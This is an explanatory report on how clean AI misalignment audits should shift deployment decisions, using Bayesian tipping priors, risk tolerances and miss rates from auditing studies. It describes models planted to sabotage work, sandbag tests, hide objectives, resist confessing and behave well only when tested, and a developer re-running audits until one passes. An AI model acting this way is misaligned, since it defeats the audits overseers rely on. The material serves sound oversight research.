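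The same arithmetic makes a high threshold fragile, because it depends on a very small miss rate that the auditor may not know precisely. Sikkens, Beekman and colleagues (2016) had this problem with pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, in *How Much Overtesting Is Needed to Safely Exclude a Diagnosis?*. Doctors first use a clinical checklist and a blood test, and scan only the patients who fail either one. Sikkens and colleagues allowed 1% of the cleared patients to have a clot, the same acceptable posterior as in the main example. In the large study they relied on, the first stage missed about 1.2% of clots and cleared 37.5% of patients without one, so the highest acceptable prior was 24%. In a later pooled analysis, the first stage missed 0.3% of clots and cleared 47.4% of patients without one, which raises the highest acceptable prior to 61.5%.

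Even within the first study, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate ran from 0.3% to 3.1%. With everything else fixed, the threshold would be about 56% at the low end of that range and about 11% at the high end. This uncertainty matters in practice because the proportion of tested patients who have a clot varies from about 10% to 39% across settings. That study based its estimate on hundreds of real clots, and no audit of a frontier model has anything comparable.

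The ratio also depends on how often acceptable models pass, not only on the miss rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes this point about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. Suppose a procedure provokes harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A clean result is then nine times as probable for an acceptable model as for an unsafe one, and the tipping prior in the main example would be 8.3%. If the procedure instead provokes harm from 85% of acceptable models, the miss rate is still 10%, but the ratio falls to 1.5 and the tipping prior to 1.5%. If both rates are 90%, a clean result is no evidence about which kind of model was tested, and the tipping prior is 1%, the same as without the test.

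Real audits can come close to that. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors cleared 32 of 49 honest pieces of research and 25 of 55 sabotaged ones, so honest work was only about 1.4 times as likely to pass. If misaligned models pass more often than aligned ones, a clean result lowers the tipping prior. With the careful deceivers imagined earlier, of which 95% pass, it falls slightly below 1%, and a person who would only just have deployed the model untested should now hold it back.

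A very high tipping prior can also result from assuming that a misaligned model would misbehave at a fixed rate during tests. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) describe a company that runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests and sees no deliberately insecure code. They start from a 50% prior probability of misalignment and assume that a misaligned assistant would misbehave in 1% of tests, independently each time. The chance that a misaligned assistant behaves well in all 1,000 is then 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, about 1 in 23,000, and the posterior probability of misalignment falls below 1 in 20,000. They call this argument naive and question it, because a strategic model might recognise tests and misbehave only in real use.

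Reporting a threshold instead of a posterior would not have protected the company from that mistake. With an acceptable posterior of 1%, the naive assumption gives a tipping prior of 99.6%, so the audit would seem to justify deployment to almost anyone. If a misaligned assistant recognises every test and behaves well in it, the miss rate is 100% and the tipping prior is 1%. The choice between those two miss rates matters far more than the 50% prior, even though the prior looks like the bold assumption in the example.

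The table also uses the same miss rate for every reader, whatever their prior. In medicine, a test's miss rate often varies with how common the disease is. Sikkens and colleagues point out that a test's accuracy depends on how severe the disease tends to be among the people tested, and that severity can change with prevalence. Something similar could happen with AI models. A reader who thinks misalignment is common may have in mind fairly crude cases that an audit would catch, while one who thinks it is rare may expect the few real cases to be subtle. They would then disagree about the miss rate as well as the prior, and each would need a separate threshold.

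### Misreading the threshold

The tipping prior depends on the audit's quality, the tolerance and the harm probability. It doesn't take the model's history into account, so it is not an estimate of the model's own chance of being misaligned. If two models passed equally good audits under the same tolerance and harm probability, they would have the same tipping prior, even if only the first came from a training method with a record of producing hidden goals. The first model would still be more worrying.

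The tipping prior can rise because deployment has become safer or because the company has become less cautious, so a higher value alone does not show that a model is safer. Suppose better monitoring cuts the harm probability in the main example from 10% to 1%. The acceptable posterior rises to 10% and the tipping prior to 25%. If the monitoring instead stays the same and the company decides to tolerate ten times as much risk, the tipping prior also rises to 25%, although deployment is no safer than before.

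People can also compare the threshold with the wrong probability. Someone who thought the chance of misalignment was 5%, then lowered it to 1.7% after reading the clean report, might conclude that the model is fit to deploy because 1.7% is below 2.9%. That counts the audit twice, once in lowering the probability and once in raising the threshold. The person should compare 5% with the tipping prior of 2.9%, or 1.7% with the acceptable posterior of 1%. Either way, the probability is too high to justify deployment. Good stressed that "prior" and "posterior" do not have to follow one another in time, so a person can form a prior after the audit if they ignore its result, though that is harder than it sounds.

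Held and colleagues mention an older complaint that reverse-Bayes methods let an analyst cheat by choosing whichever prior gives the desired conclusion. Calculating a threshold is not cheating, because nobody has to adopt the threshold as their own prior. But a developer who learns that the tipping prior is 2.9% and then announces a prior of 2% invites the same doubt as the belimumab reviewers did. In both cases, people should write down their priors before anyone calculates the threshold.

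### Why not just publish the posterior?

Mathematically, the tipping prior adds nothing to the ordinary formula. Anyone who has the miss rate, the pass rate, the tolerance and the harm probability can put in their own prior and work out their residual risk. A published posterior would also be enough to recover the strength of the audit, as long as the auditor published the prior behind it. For example, if a prior of 10% became a posterior of 3.6%, the odds of misalignment fell from 1:9 to 1:27, so the likelihood ratio was three.

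Reporting a tipping prior leaves readers to supply the disputed number themselves. Colquhoun had earlier estimated how often significant findings are false, assuming a 10% prior probability that a tested effect is real. Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015), in *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’*, called that value "wholly unrealistic", while admitting that they had no more idea of the true one than Colquhoun did. For a p-value close to 0.05, a prior of 10% gives a 76% chance that the finding is false, and a prior of 50% gives 26%. The required prior of 87% doesn't depend on either choice. People who accept Colquhoun's likelihood ratio can accept that figure too, and argue directly about whether experimenters are ever that sure of an effect in advance. An auditor who publishes the tipping prior of 2.9% instead of a posterior likewise lets readers argue directly about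 whether the prior is that low.

Calculating the tipping prior helps only if the prior is the main thing in dispute. If people broadly agree on the prior but disagree about the audit, it makes more sense to solve the equation for the miss rate. Someone who starts from 10% in the main example needs a likelihood ratio of at least 11, which with a pass rate of 90% means a miss rate of no more than about 8%. They can then ask whether the audit is likely to have been that good. Kaur's method also starts from the prior. It uses the prior odds, and how much worse an unsafe deployment is than a needless delay, to calculate how strong the evidence from a clean result must be. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad needs a likelihood ratio of 100. Kaur wants laboratories to report the prior odds they used along with the ratio they achieved, so that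 an outsider who disagrees with the prior can redo the calculation.

Leaving the prior to the reader assumes that the reader has one, but many people, whether or not they are worried about misalignment, have never put a number on it. They can find one using what Good called the device of imaginary results, by asking what evidence would be only just enough to justify deployment. Suppose a board member accepts the 1% posterior and, after some thought, says that she would be barely comfortable deploying the model if it had passed an audit that misses one misaligned model in 20 and passes 90% of aligned ones. That audit has a likelihood ratio of 18, so her answer implies prior odds of 18 to 99, or a prior of about 15%. With that prior, the audit in the main example should not satisfy her. Her answer may be no steadier than a direct guess, but if 15% seems absurd to her, either her prior or her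 demand on the audit needs another look.

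## Setting the tolerance and the probability of harm

The main example assumed a harm probability of 10% and a tolerance of 0.1%, which give an acceptable posterior of 1%. Neither number comes from the audit, but a tenfold error in either one moves the tipping prior about as far as a tenfold error in the miss rate. The harm probability is a factual estimate, though a difficult one, while the tolerance is a choice about how much risk to impose.

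### From a misaligned model to serious harm

A misaligned model causes serious harm only if it is capable of it, has access to something it could damage, finds and takes an opportunity, and gets past the safeguards. The harm probability is the product of those four chances, each judged on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. Suppose a misaligned model has a 50% chance of being capable enough, an 80% chance of having the access it needs, a 50% chance of finding and taking an opportunity, and a 50% chance of evading the safeguards. Then

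h = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1

Capability may currently matter most. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged in October 2026 that the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because their capabilities were limited. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts models into three tiers for loss of control. A model in the lowest tier deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios. A model in the middle tier can reliably evade many kinds of evaluation, including monitoring of its written reasoning. In the top tier, monitoring cannot reliably rule out that the model is evading human control. Moving up a tier therefore raises the harm probability, both by raising the first factor and by making the safeguards more likely to fail, and it also raises the audit's miss rate.

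Access depends on the deployment. A coding assistant that proposes changes for a person to approve has less access than the same model with the passwords to a company's servers. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that many companies' safety frameworks focus on what models can do and tend to do, and cover less systematically what a particular deployment allows them to do.

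The longer a model works without interruption, the more chances it has to take unwanted actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, whose persistence gave it more of these chances. Staff saw failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. They paused access, then restored it in limited form after adding new tests and monitoring of whole sequences of actions.

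Safeguards also change from one stage to the next. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company keeps models in isolated environments during research, monitors them closely in internal use, and adds protections against misuse and misalignment at scale for public release. The same clean audit could justify one stage but not another.

Multiplying four moderate probabilities gives a small number, and it is easy to make it too small. The last factor should be estimated for models that can cause serious harm and have already passed the audit, which are probably better than most at evading safeguards. If the safeguards stop half of all misaligned models but only a tenth of these, the probability of harm is 18% instead of 10%, and the tipping prior falls from 2.9% to 1.6%.

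### When the audit stops mattering

Better monitoring could instead cut the last factor from 50% to 5%. This lowers the harm probability to 1%, which gives the tipping prior of 25% calculated earlier. At a harm probability of 0.2%, the tipping prior is 75%. At 0.1% or less, deployment is justified at any prior, so the case for it depends entirely on the evidence for the harm probability and not on the audit.

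To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the harm probability is below 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 independent and realistic trials with no harmful outcomes. The trials would also have to involve misaligned models that were trying to cause harm. A model that holds back during tests would produce the same results, so concealment can make both the harm estimate and the audit unreliable.

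### A limit or a trade-off

Regulators of dangerous industries often express the tolerance as an absolute limit. Ziosi and colleagues cite a US aviation rule under which a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most 1 in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Operators must reduce risks between those limits as far as is reasonably practicable, which is a common principle in safety engineering.

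If the tolerance had an upper and a lower limit, an audit would have two tipping priors. Replacing the 0.1% tolerance in the main example with the nuclear figures gives a tipping prior of 0.3% for the upper limit and 0.003% for the lower. Someone whose prior was between these two would accept deployment only if the developer had already taken every reasonably practicable precaution.

The other approach weighs the benefits of deployment against its harms. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, used this reasoning to decide when doctors should treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Treatment helps a patient who has the disease and harms one who does not, so there is a probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. Withholding a model is like treating the patient, because it prevents a loss if the model is misaligned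 and gives up the benefit if the model is aligned.

Let B be the benefit of deploying an aligned model and L the expected loss from deploying a misaligned one, both compared with not deploying. If the posterior is x, the expected gain from deployment is

(1 − x)B − xL

At the acceptable posterior, q, this gain is zero, so (1 − q)B = qL and

q = B / (B + L)

If the loss is 99 times the benefit, q is 1%, as in the main example.

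L already allows for the possibility that a misaligned model does no harm, so the decision-maker should not divide by the harm probability again. The two approaches agree if a misaligned model that does no harm is as useful as an aligned one. Let D be the loss if the harm happens. Deployment then breaks even when the residual risk of harm is B / (B + D). If D is 999 times B, that is 0.1%, the tolerance in the main example, and dividing it by a harm probability of 10% gives the same 1%. Someone who picks 0.1% because it sounds cautious is acting as though the harm would be about 1,000 times as large as the benefit, and might not believe that on reflection.

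Pauker and Kassirer also derived two thresholds for the probability of disease before a test. Doctors should test only patients who fall between them. The upper threshold corresponds to the tipping prior. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) explain in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* that it is the prior from which a negative test leaves exactly the probability at which treatment becomes worthwhile. In one study they review, treatment became worthwhile at 3.4% for unstable hospital patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis outside the brain, and the upper threshold was 23%. The main example also has a lower threshold. A bad result is seven times as probable for a misaligned model as for an aligned one (70% against 10%), so anyone whose prior is below about 0.14% would deploy the model even if it failed the audit.

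A threshold calculated from people's values can differ greatly from the one they give when asked directly. In the studies that de Rooij and colleagues review, most doctors said they would not treat possible tuberculosis at probabilities below 20% to 50%, but calculations from the harms of the disease and of the treatment gave a threshold of about 2% to 3%. Doctors may feel worse about a death caused by unnecessary treatment than about one they failed to prevent, which could explain the gap. In AI, deployment is the act that could cause deaths, so the same feeling would push people towards a lower acceptable posterior than their own values imply, though commercial pressure could easily push them towards a higher one.

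The trade-off also lets a developer raise the tipping prior by claiming a larger benefit. In the main example, doubling the estimated benefit without changing the loss raises it from 2.9% to 5.7%. The benefit also depends on the alternative to deploying now. If B is the benefit of a year's use and one more month of work would remove the danger, deploying today gains only a month's benefit, and the tipping prior falls to about 0.25%. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, partly because it is hard to apply to harms that nobody can quantify.

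Duffey's *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) combines the two approaches in a rule for choosing among an AI system's possible courses of action. Institutions first set limits on the probability of breaking a constraint and on the average loss in the worst cases. Only options within those limits are then compared on expected benefit. Applied to deployment, a rule like this would prevent a large promised benefit from raising the tolerance. Setting the limits first seems right when the developer is the one estimating the benefit.

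### What developers and regulators have published

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies for keeping risks at "an acceptable level". These policies mostly specify capabilities that trigger extra precautions and do not state how much risk the company will accept. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider direct limits on risk more principled. Their example is a rule that an AI system must not increase, by more than Y percentage points, the likelihood that cybercriminals cause X amount of economic damage, but they do not give values for X and Y.

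OpenAI has quantified the harm but not its probability. Its governance framework covers risks of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, and OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable levels". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* instead uses the phrase "sufficiently minimized" and defines severe harm as the death or injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the *Preparedness Framework* a score of 0% for a fully quantitative risk tolerance. The two definitions of harm need separate calculations because a misaligned model is more likely to cause 50 deaths than thousands. A harm probability estimated for one definition therefore cannot be combined with a tolerance chosen for the other.

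Regulators have not supplied the missing probability. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to judge the residual risk acceptable, and a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST calls for comparing it with a defined tolerance. As *Acceptable Misalignment* points out, neither specifies what is acceptable. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models does require a safety margin to allow for changes such as later gains in capability or the disabling of safeguards.

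An auditor could provide that margin by halving the tolerance, which lowers the tipping prior in the main example to 1.5%. But the auditor should apply the margin only once and state it explicitly. If cautious colleagues also double the harm probability and the miss rate, the tipping prior drops to 0.37%, and readers cannot tell how much of the drop comes from deliberate caution.

None of these policies and rules gives a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe from a misaligned model, so the 0.1% in the main example is only illustrative. Using aviation's one in a billion as the tolerance would make the audit useless to almost everyone. If a misaligned model had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, a reader with a 10% prior probability of misalignment would need a clean result to be about 11 million times as probable for an aligned model as for a misaligned one. OpenAI's *Towards safety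 cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, acknowledges that it is hard to make safety arguments for AI as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

Even a modest number would be easier to criticise than a phrase. The research institute MIRI considers current approaches to superintelligent AI likely to end in disaster. Its paper *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* invites companies that think the chance of catastrophe is acceptably low to quantify that belief in public. Publishing a tolerance and a harm probability would partly do this.

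### Can a number make a risk acceptable?

*Acceptable Misalignment* concerns robots that keep learning after release and leaves systems based on language models to future work. But its requirements that residual risk be limited, justified and open to revision apply equally to a model without a body. The paper compares the problem to building a playground. Children will fall whatever the builder does, but softer ground makes the falls less serious. Before calling the playground safe, parents would want to know not only that most falls are minor, but also whether one part of it causes the bad injuries, which children are most exposed, and whether the builder could reasonably have done more.

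A numerical tolerance limits the probability of one defined harm. The paper's idea of a limited risk also includes how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are and whether the damage can be reversed. An auditor could account for some of this by setting separate tolerances for reversible and irreversible harms, each with its own harm probability and tipping prior.

The paper also holds that a low probability does not make catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable. A more workable reading is that a low probability is not enough by itself, which fits the paper's further demand for a justification. Read strictly, the claim would set the tolerance at zero, and no audit could then justify deploying a model that had any chance of being misaligned and causing a catastrophe. Aviation regulators, by comparison, accept a tiny chance of a fatal crash.

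The number does little to meet that demand. The calculation would give the same residual risk of 0.1% even if that risk fell mostly on people who gain nothing from the model, or who put up with the risk because they lack information or alternatives. The number needs to be accompanied by an argument that addresses the paper's questions about who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it and who can obtain protection or redress.

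The tipping prior is most useful for revising a decision. OpenAI has committed to documenting foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a risk may no longer hold. A company can use the tipping prior to state some of those conditions exactly. Suppose it relied on a harm probability of 1% and later learns that its monitoring fails ten times as often as it thought. The tipping prior falls from 25% to 2.9%, and a board member whose prior is 10% should withdraw her approval.

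### Per deployment or per year

A tolerance also needs a unit. *Upper bounds on tolerable risk* collects limits from several industries, including aviation limits per flight-hour and US space limits per launch. The choice of unit matters because a small risk per hour can add up to a much larger one over many hours. If the chance of a failure is exactly one in a billion per flight-hour, a fleet that flies a million hours has a 0.1% chance of that failure.

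Suppose an AI company tolerates a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per year and plans ten deployments, each with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that year if the model is misaligned. If the company divides the tolerance equally, each deployment gets 0.01%. The acceptable posterior probability of misalignment is then 0.1%, and the tipping prior falls from 2.9% to 0.3%. If the company instead applied the full 0.1% to each deployment, it would accept a total risk of up to about 1% a year.

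Equal shares work for ten different models whose chances of misalignment are unrelated. They are slightly too strict for ten deployments of one model, because either all ten are misaligned or none are. Suppose each deployment of a misaligned model independently has a 10% chance of causing the harm. The chance that at least one of the ten does is then 65%, and the tipping prior for all ten together is 0.46%.

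The harm probability must cover the same period as the tolerance. A misaligned model with a 1% chance of causing harm each month has about an 11% chance over a year. Comparing the monthly figure with a yearly tolerance of 0.1% would give a tipping prior of 25% instead of the correct 2.6%.

The tolerance may also have to cover dangers other than misalignment. OpenAI's governance framework also covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation. If a total tolerance of 0.1% were split equally among those three and loss of control, the tipping prior in the main example would be about 0.75%. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks often lack guidance on how to add up separate risks.

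Many developers compare each model with a baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's, instead of setting a fixed limit on total risk. Ziosi and colleagues warn that shifting baselines can let the absolute risk grow unnoticed. If each release may add 0.1 percentage points to the previous release's risk, ten releases can add one percentage point even though each met the rule.

### Whose tolerance?

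People exposed to the risk may reject the developer's tolerance, because the developer collects the revenue while most victims of a catastrophe would be outsiders. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that a treatment threshold depends on how clinicians and informed patients weigh risks and benefits. Unlike a doctor, who can ask the patient, a developer cannot ask everyone a catastrophe might affect.

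*Establishing AI risk thresholds*, a report by the think tank CFG, found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries by weighing a technology's benefits against its possible harm. Companies then have to show that their products are safe enough. Researchers have also proposed consulting the public or panels of affected groups about limits for AI.

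Until someone with that authority sets a limit, an auditor can publish the tipping prior for several tolerances. The table lists these priors for the audit in the main example.

| Tolerance (t) | Harm probability of 1% | Harm probability of 10% | Harm probability of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Any prior | 25% | 5.8% |
| 0.1% | 25% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| 0.01% | 2.9% | 0.3% | 0.06% |
| 0.001% | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.006% |

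The table shows when a disagreement about the tolerance changes the decision. If the probability of harm is 10%, a reader with a 5% prior would refuse deployment at any tolerance of 0.1% or lower, so she doesn't need to choose among the last three rows. A reader with a 1% prior does, because he would accept deployment at a tolerance of 0.1% but refuse it at 0.01%.

Publishing the table lets a reader who would tolerate only a 0.001% risk see that the developer's verdict does not follow from her values. But the developer still chooses which row to act on, so neither reader gets a say in the decision.

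## Estimating how often an audit misses misalignment

The main example assumed that the audit misses 30% of misaligned models and passes 90% of aligned ones. To measure those rates, auditors would need models already known to be aligned or misaligned, and nobody knows this about real frontier models. So researchers train a fault into some models, leave others sound, and ask auditors to judge them all without telling them which are which. They can then estimate the miss rate as the share of faulty models that the auditors clear, and the pass rate as the share of sound models that they clear.

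Many experiments include only faulty models. They are useful for comparing auditing tools, but a tool that flagged every model would get a perfect score, so these experiments cannot be used to estimate the likelihood ratio of a clean result.

### Blind audits of planted models

The closest test of a real pre-deployment audit comes from Anthropic, where Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. They added two benign versions, and an automated agent put all five through the company's usual test scenarios. A human researcher then had two hours to decide which were saboteurs. He got all five right, and wrote of the saboteurs that there was a ">97% chance that they're trying to sabotage us".

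That is a miss rate of zero, but on only three models, none of which had learned to hide what it was doing. The result also depended on the human, because a company relying only on the automated agent's scores and summary would have missed two of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear sabotage by both in individual transcripts, but left this out when summarising thousands of them.

The pass rate depends on what counts as clean. The auditor put the chance of sabotage below 50% for both benign models, but he also saw some red flags he would have followed up in a real audit. Both models therefore passed if clean means "probably not a saboteur", but neither passed if it means "nothing left to investigate".

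Auditors did much worse when someone was trying to fool them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the UK AI Security Institute to detect models that deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities. One team prepared two such models and three benign ones, and gave some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms. The other team spent 160 person-hours auditing the five models. It flagged all three benign models and one of the underperformers, and cleared only the other underperformer.

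Those counts should not be taken literally, because they come from only five models, and few developers would design a sound model to look suspicious. If they were taken literally, a clean verdict would prove that a model was misaligned. Taylor and colleagues say that they had too few models to estimate detection rates. In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models. They found the underperformer they had missed, but they still misjudged three of the five models. Training on a single correct answer restored the underperformers' full ability, but it sometimes improved the benign models too, so it was better at removing underperformance than at detecting it.

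Studies that included no aligned models have produced a wide range of detection rates. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four human teams uncovered a model's hidden objective in an earlier auditing game, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). All four teams examined the same model, so the result is better evidence of how detection varies between teams than between models. An AI agent in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* found seven of ten planted behaviours.

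Sheshadri and colleagues found that an audit's success depended heavily on how the model had been trained. They built 56 models, planting each of 14 behaviours through either example conversations or invented documents that described the behaviour, then using either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess. Averaged across tools, their AI investigator's success rate at naming the right behaviour was 51.3% on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The rate was 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. With the best tool, which gives the model many varied passages to continue, the investigator succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easiest group. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary questioning by more than about two percentage points.

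If every failed run counts as a clean result and sound models pass 90% of the time, the tipping prior in the main example would be roughly 6.4% for the best tool on the easiest group and 1.2% for the average tool on the hardest. The benchmark has no sound models, so the 90% is pure assumption.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability tools examine a model's internal computations, while behavioural tests only examine what it does and says. On the easiest group of models, five interpretability tools raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the success rate by almost four percentage points. The researchers found that a noisy tool can distract the investigator from questions that would have worked.

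These tools made a large difference in some cases. One model had a hidden bias against AI regulation, which the investigator found in only one of 16 runs with ordinary questioning. The investigator found it in 14 runs with a tool that describes the model's internal activity in words, but in 15 with a behavioural tool that forces the model to begin its answer in a chosen way.

In the contest at the UK institute, detectors trained on the models' internal activity correctly flagged deception in one underperformer. They also raised false alarms over the decoy habits, and the auditors had trouble deciding when to trust them. Adding interpretability to a behavioural audit may therefore help, but auditors should not assume it lowers the miss rate without testing this on models like the one they are judging.

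### Auditors judging research transcripts

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (November 2026) gives the fullest counts of both kinds of error. Its auditors judged transcripts of experiments rather than models. One researcher ran ten AI safety experiments honestly, then made twelve sabotaged attempts at nine of the same questions. Twenty-five auditors judged the transcripts one at a time, spending 90 minutes on each. They had AI assistance, could run their own experiments, and knew that about half the transcripts involved sabotage.

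At the end, each auditor gave a probability that the work was sabotaged. With a threshold of 50%, they flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged cases and 17 of 49 honest ones. The miss rate is therefore 25 ÷ 55, or 0.45, and the pass rate for honest work is 32 ÷ 49, or 0.65. Dividing the pass rate by the miss rate gives the ratio of 1.4 mentioned earlier. If an audit of models had the same rates, the tipping prior in the main example would be 1.4%, compared with 1% without an audit, so the audit would change the decision only for people whose priors lie between those two values.

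Lowering the threshold for flagging a case makes the miss rate look much better. If auditors flag everything they consider at least 30% likely to be sabotage, they catch 82% of the sabotaged cases, and the miss rate falls to 18%. But they also flag 73% of the honest ones. An honest case is then only 1.5 times as likely to pass as a sabotaged one, and the tipping prior is 1.5%, so cutting the miss rate by more than half gains almost nothing. Publishing only the 18% would be misleading, because it reflects auditors flagging more cases of both kinds rather than getting better at telling them apart.

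Even the ratio of 1.4 is uncertain. In the same study, auditors expressed more suspicion in a randomly chosen audit of sabotaged work than in one of honest work 59% of the time, with a 95% interval from 37% to 77%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The rates might also change in practice, because these auditors expected sabotage half the time. Auditors who expect it once in a hundred cases would probably clear more of both sabotaged and honest work, which would raise both the miss rate and the pass rate.

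The best AI auditors seem to do better than the human auditors, though the gap could be chance. On the same measure, GPT-6 Astra scored 74% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 73%, without being able to run experiments. It is hard to say how any of these rates would carry over to whole models. Auditors can question a model and put it in new situations, which they cannot do with a transcript, but a model can also adapt its behaviour to the audit.

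### Twenty models and no misses

Even if a new audit catches all 20 planted models in a test, 20 models are too few to establish that its miss rate is zero. Putting a miss rate of zero into the formula gives a tipping prior of 100%, so a clean result would justify deployment for anyone not already certain that the model was misaligned.

One remedy is to use an upper bound on the miss rate. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all 20 models is (1 − m)²⁰, assuming the models are independent. This chance is 5% when m is 13.9%, and lower for any higher miss rate. With a miss rate of 13.9% and a pass rate of 90%, the tipping prior is 6.1%.

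The other remedy is to use the mean miss rate, assuming a uniform prior, which treats every miss rate from 0 to 100% as equally probable before the test. After no misses in 20, Bayes' theorem gives a mean of 1/22, or 4.5%, and the tipping prior is 16.7%. The table shows both calculations for other results, with the pass rate still at 90%.

| Planted models | Missed | Mean miss rate | Tipping prior from the mean | 95% upper bound | Tipping prior from the bound |
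|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 20% | 4.3% | 63.2% | 1.4% |
| 20 | 0 | 4.5% | 16.7% | 13.9% | 6.1% |
| 20 | 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 21.6% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 0 | 1.0% | 48.1% | 3.0% | 23.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 0.3% | 73.3% | 1.0% | 47.8% |

The first row matches the number of saboteurs in Anthropic's blind audit. Catching all three is encouraging, but an audit that misses half of all saboteurs would also do so one time in eight.

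For a single decision, the right input is the mean miss rate. Suppose the miss rate is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. A misaligned model then has a 10% chance of passing, the same as if the miss rate were known to be 10%, so the tipping prior is 8.3%. Averaging the tipping priors instead of the miss rates would give a figure that is far too high. The tipping prior is 47.6% at a miss rate of 1% and 4.6% at a miss rate of 19%, which average to 26%.

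A bound is more appropriate when a regulator wants 95% confidence that the miss rate is no worse than claimed, or when a developer will use the same audit on many models. If the true miss rate is 14%, it is 14% for every model, so an underestimate does not average out over time. A bound also avoids the need to agree on which miss rates seemed probable before the test. The uniform prior is only a convention. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to very high and very low miss rates, which would lower the mean miss rate after 20 successes to 2.4% and raise the tipping prior to 27.6%.

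An upper bound on the audit's miss rate already includes a safety margin, but lowering it requires testing the audit on many models with planted misalignment. In the main example, satisfying someone with a 10% prior requires a bound of about 8% or lower, which means the audit must catch 36 planted models without a miss.

Those 36 have to be different models. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their investigator 16 times on each of 56 models with each tool, or 896 runs per tool, but the models had only 14 planted behaviours among them. Ordinary questioning found a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and the bias against AI regulation in one of 16. Repeating the audit on the same models gives a more precise miss rate for those models but does little to show how often the audit would miss a different fault.

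### Trying again until the result is clean

A developer whose model fails an audit might be tempted to run it again. Suppose the developer allows up to three attempts and reports the first clean result. If the attempts are independent and the model stays misaligned, the chance that at least one of them is clean is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

so the miss rate has risen from 30% to 66%. An aligned model almost always passes at some point, with a probability of 99.9%. The ratio falls from 3 to 1.5 and the tipping prior from 2.9% to 1.5%. With enough attempts, every model passes eventually, and the clean result is worth nothing.

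If the developer instead required all three results to be clean, the miss rate would be 0.3³, or 2.7%, and the pass rate 0.9³, or 73%. The ratio would be 27 and the tipping prior 21%. Both rules use the same audit and may involve the same number of runs, so a report that the model "passed" also needs to state how many results had to be clean.

A reader who learns that the first two attempts failed should require an even lower prior before accepting deployment. A failure is seven times as probable for a misaligned model as for an aligned one, and a pass is three times as probable for an aligned model. Two failures and one pass therefore give a combined ratio of 1/7 × 1/7 × 3, or about 0.06, which puts the tipping prior at about 0.06%.

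If retraining between audits removes the misalignment, the next audit tests a different model, with its own prior. If it removes only the signs that the audit looks for, the same audit will miss the misalignment nearly every time. Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately did something similar to make their models harder to audit. They collected confessions that an automated questioner had drawn out, rewrote them without the revealing parts, and trained the models on the result.

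### Combining different audits

The figure of 27 for three clean results came from cubing the ratio for one audit. This works only if the audits' errors are independent given whether the model is aligned. Passing the first audit must not make passing the second more likely, either among misaligned models or among aligned ones.

Suppose two audits each miss 30% of misaligned models and pass 90% of aligned ones. If their errors are independent, both miss 9% and both pass 81%, so the ratio is 9 and the tipping prior is 8.3%. If the second audit makes exactly the same errors as the first, on both misaligned and aligned models, it adds nothing and the tipping prior stays at 2.9%. If the errors are partly correlated, the tipping prior falls between these values. For example, suppose 70% of the misaligned models that passed the first audit also pass the second, along with 95% of the aligned ones.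 The second clean result then multiplies the ratio by 0.95 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4, instead of the 3 for independent errors, and the tipping prior is about 4%.

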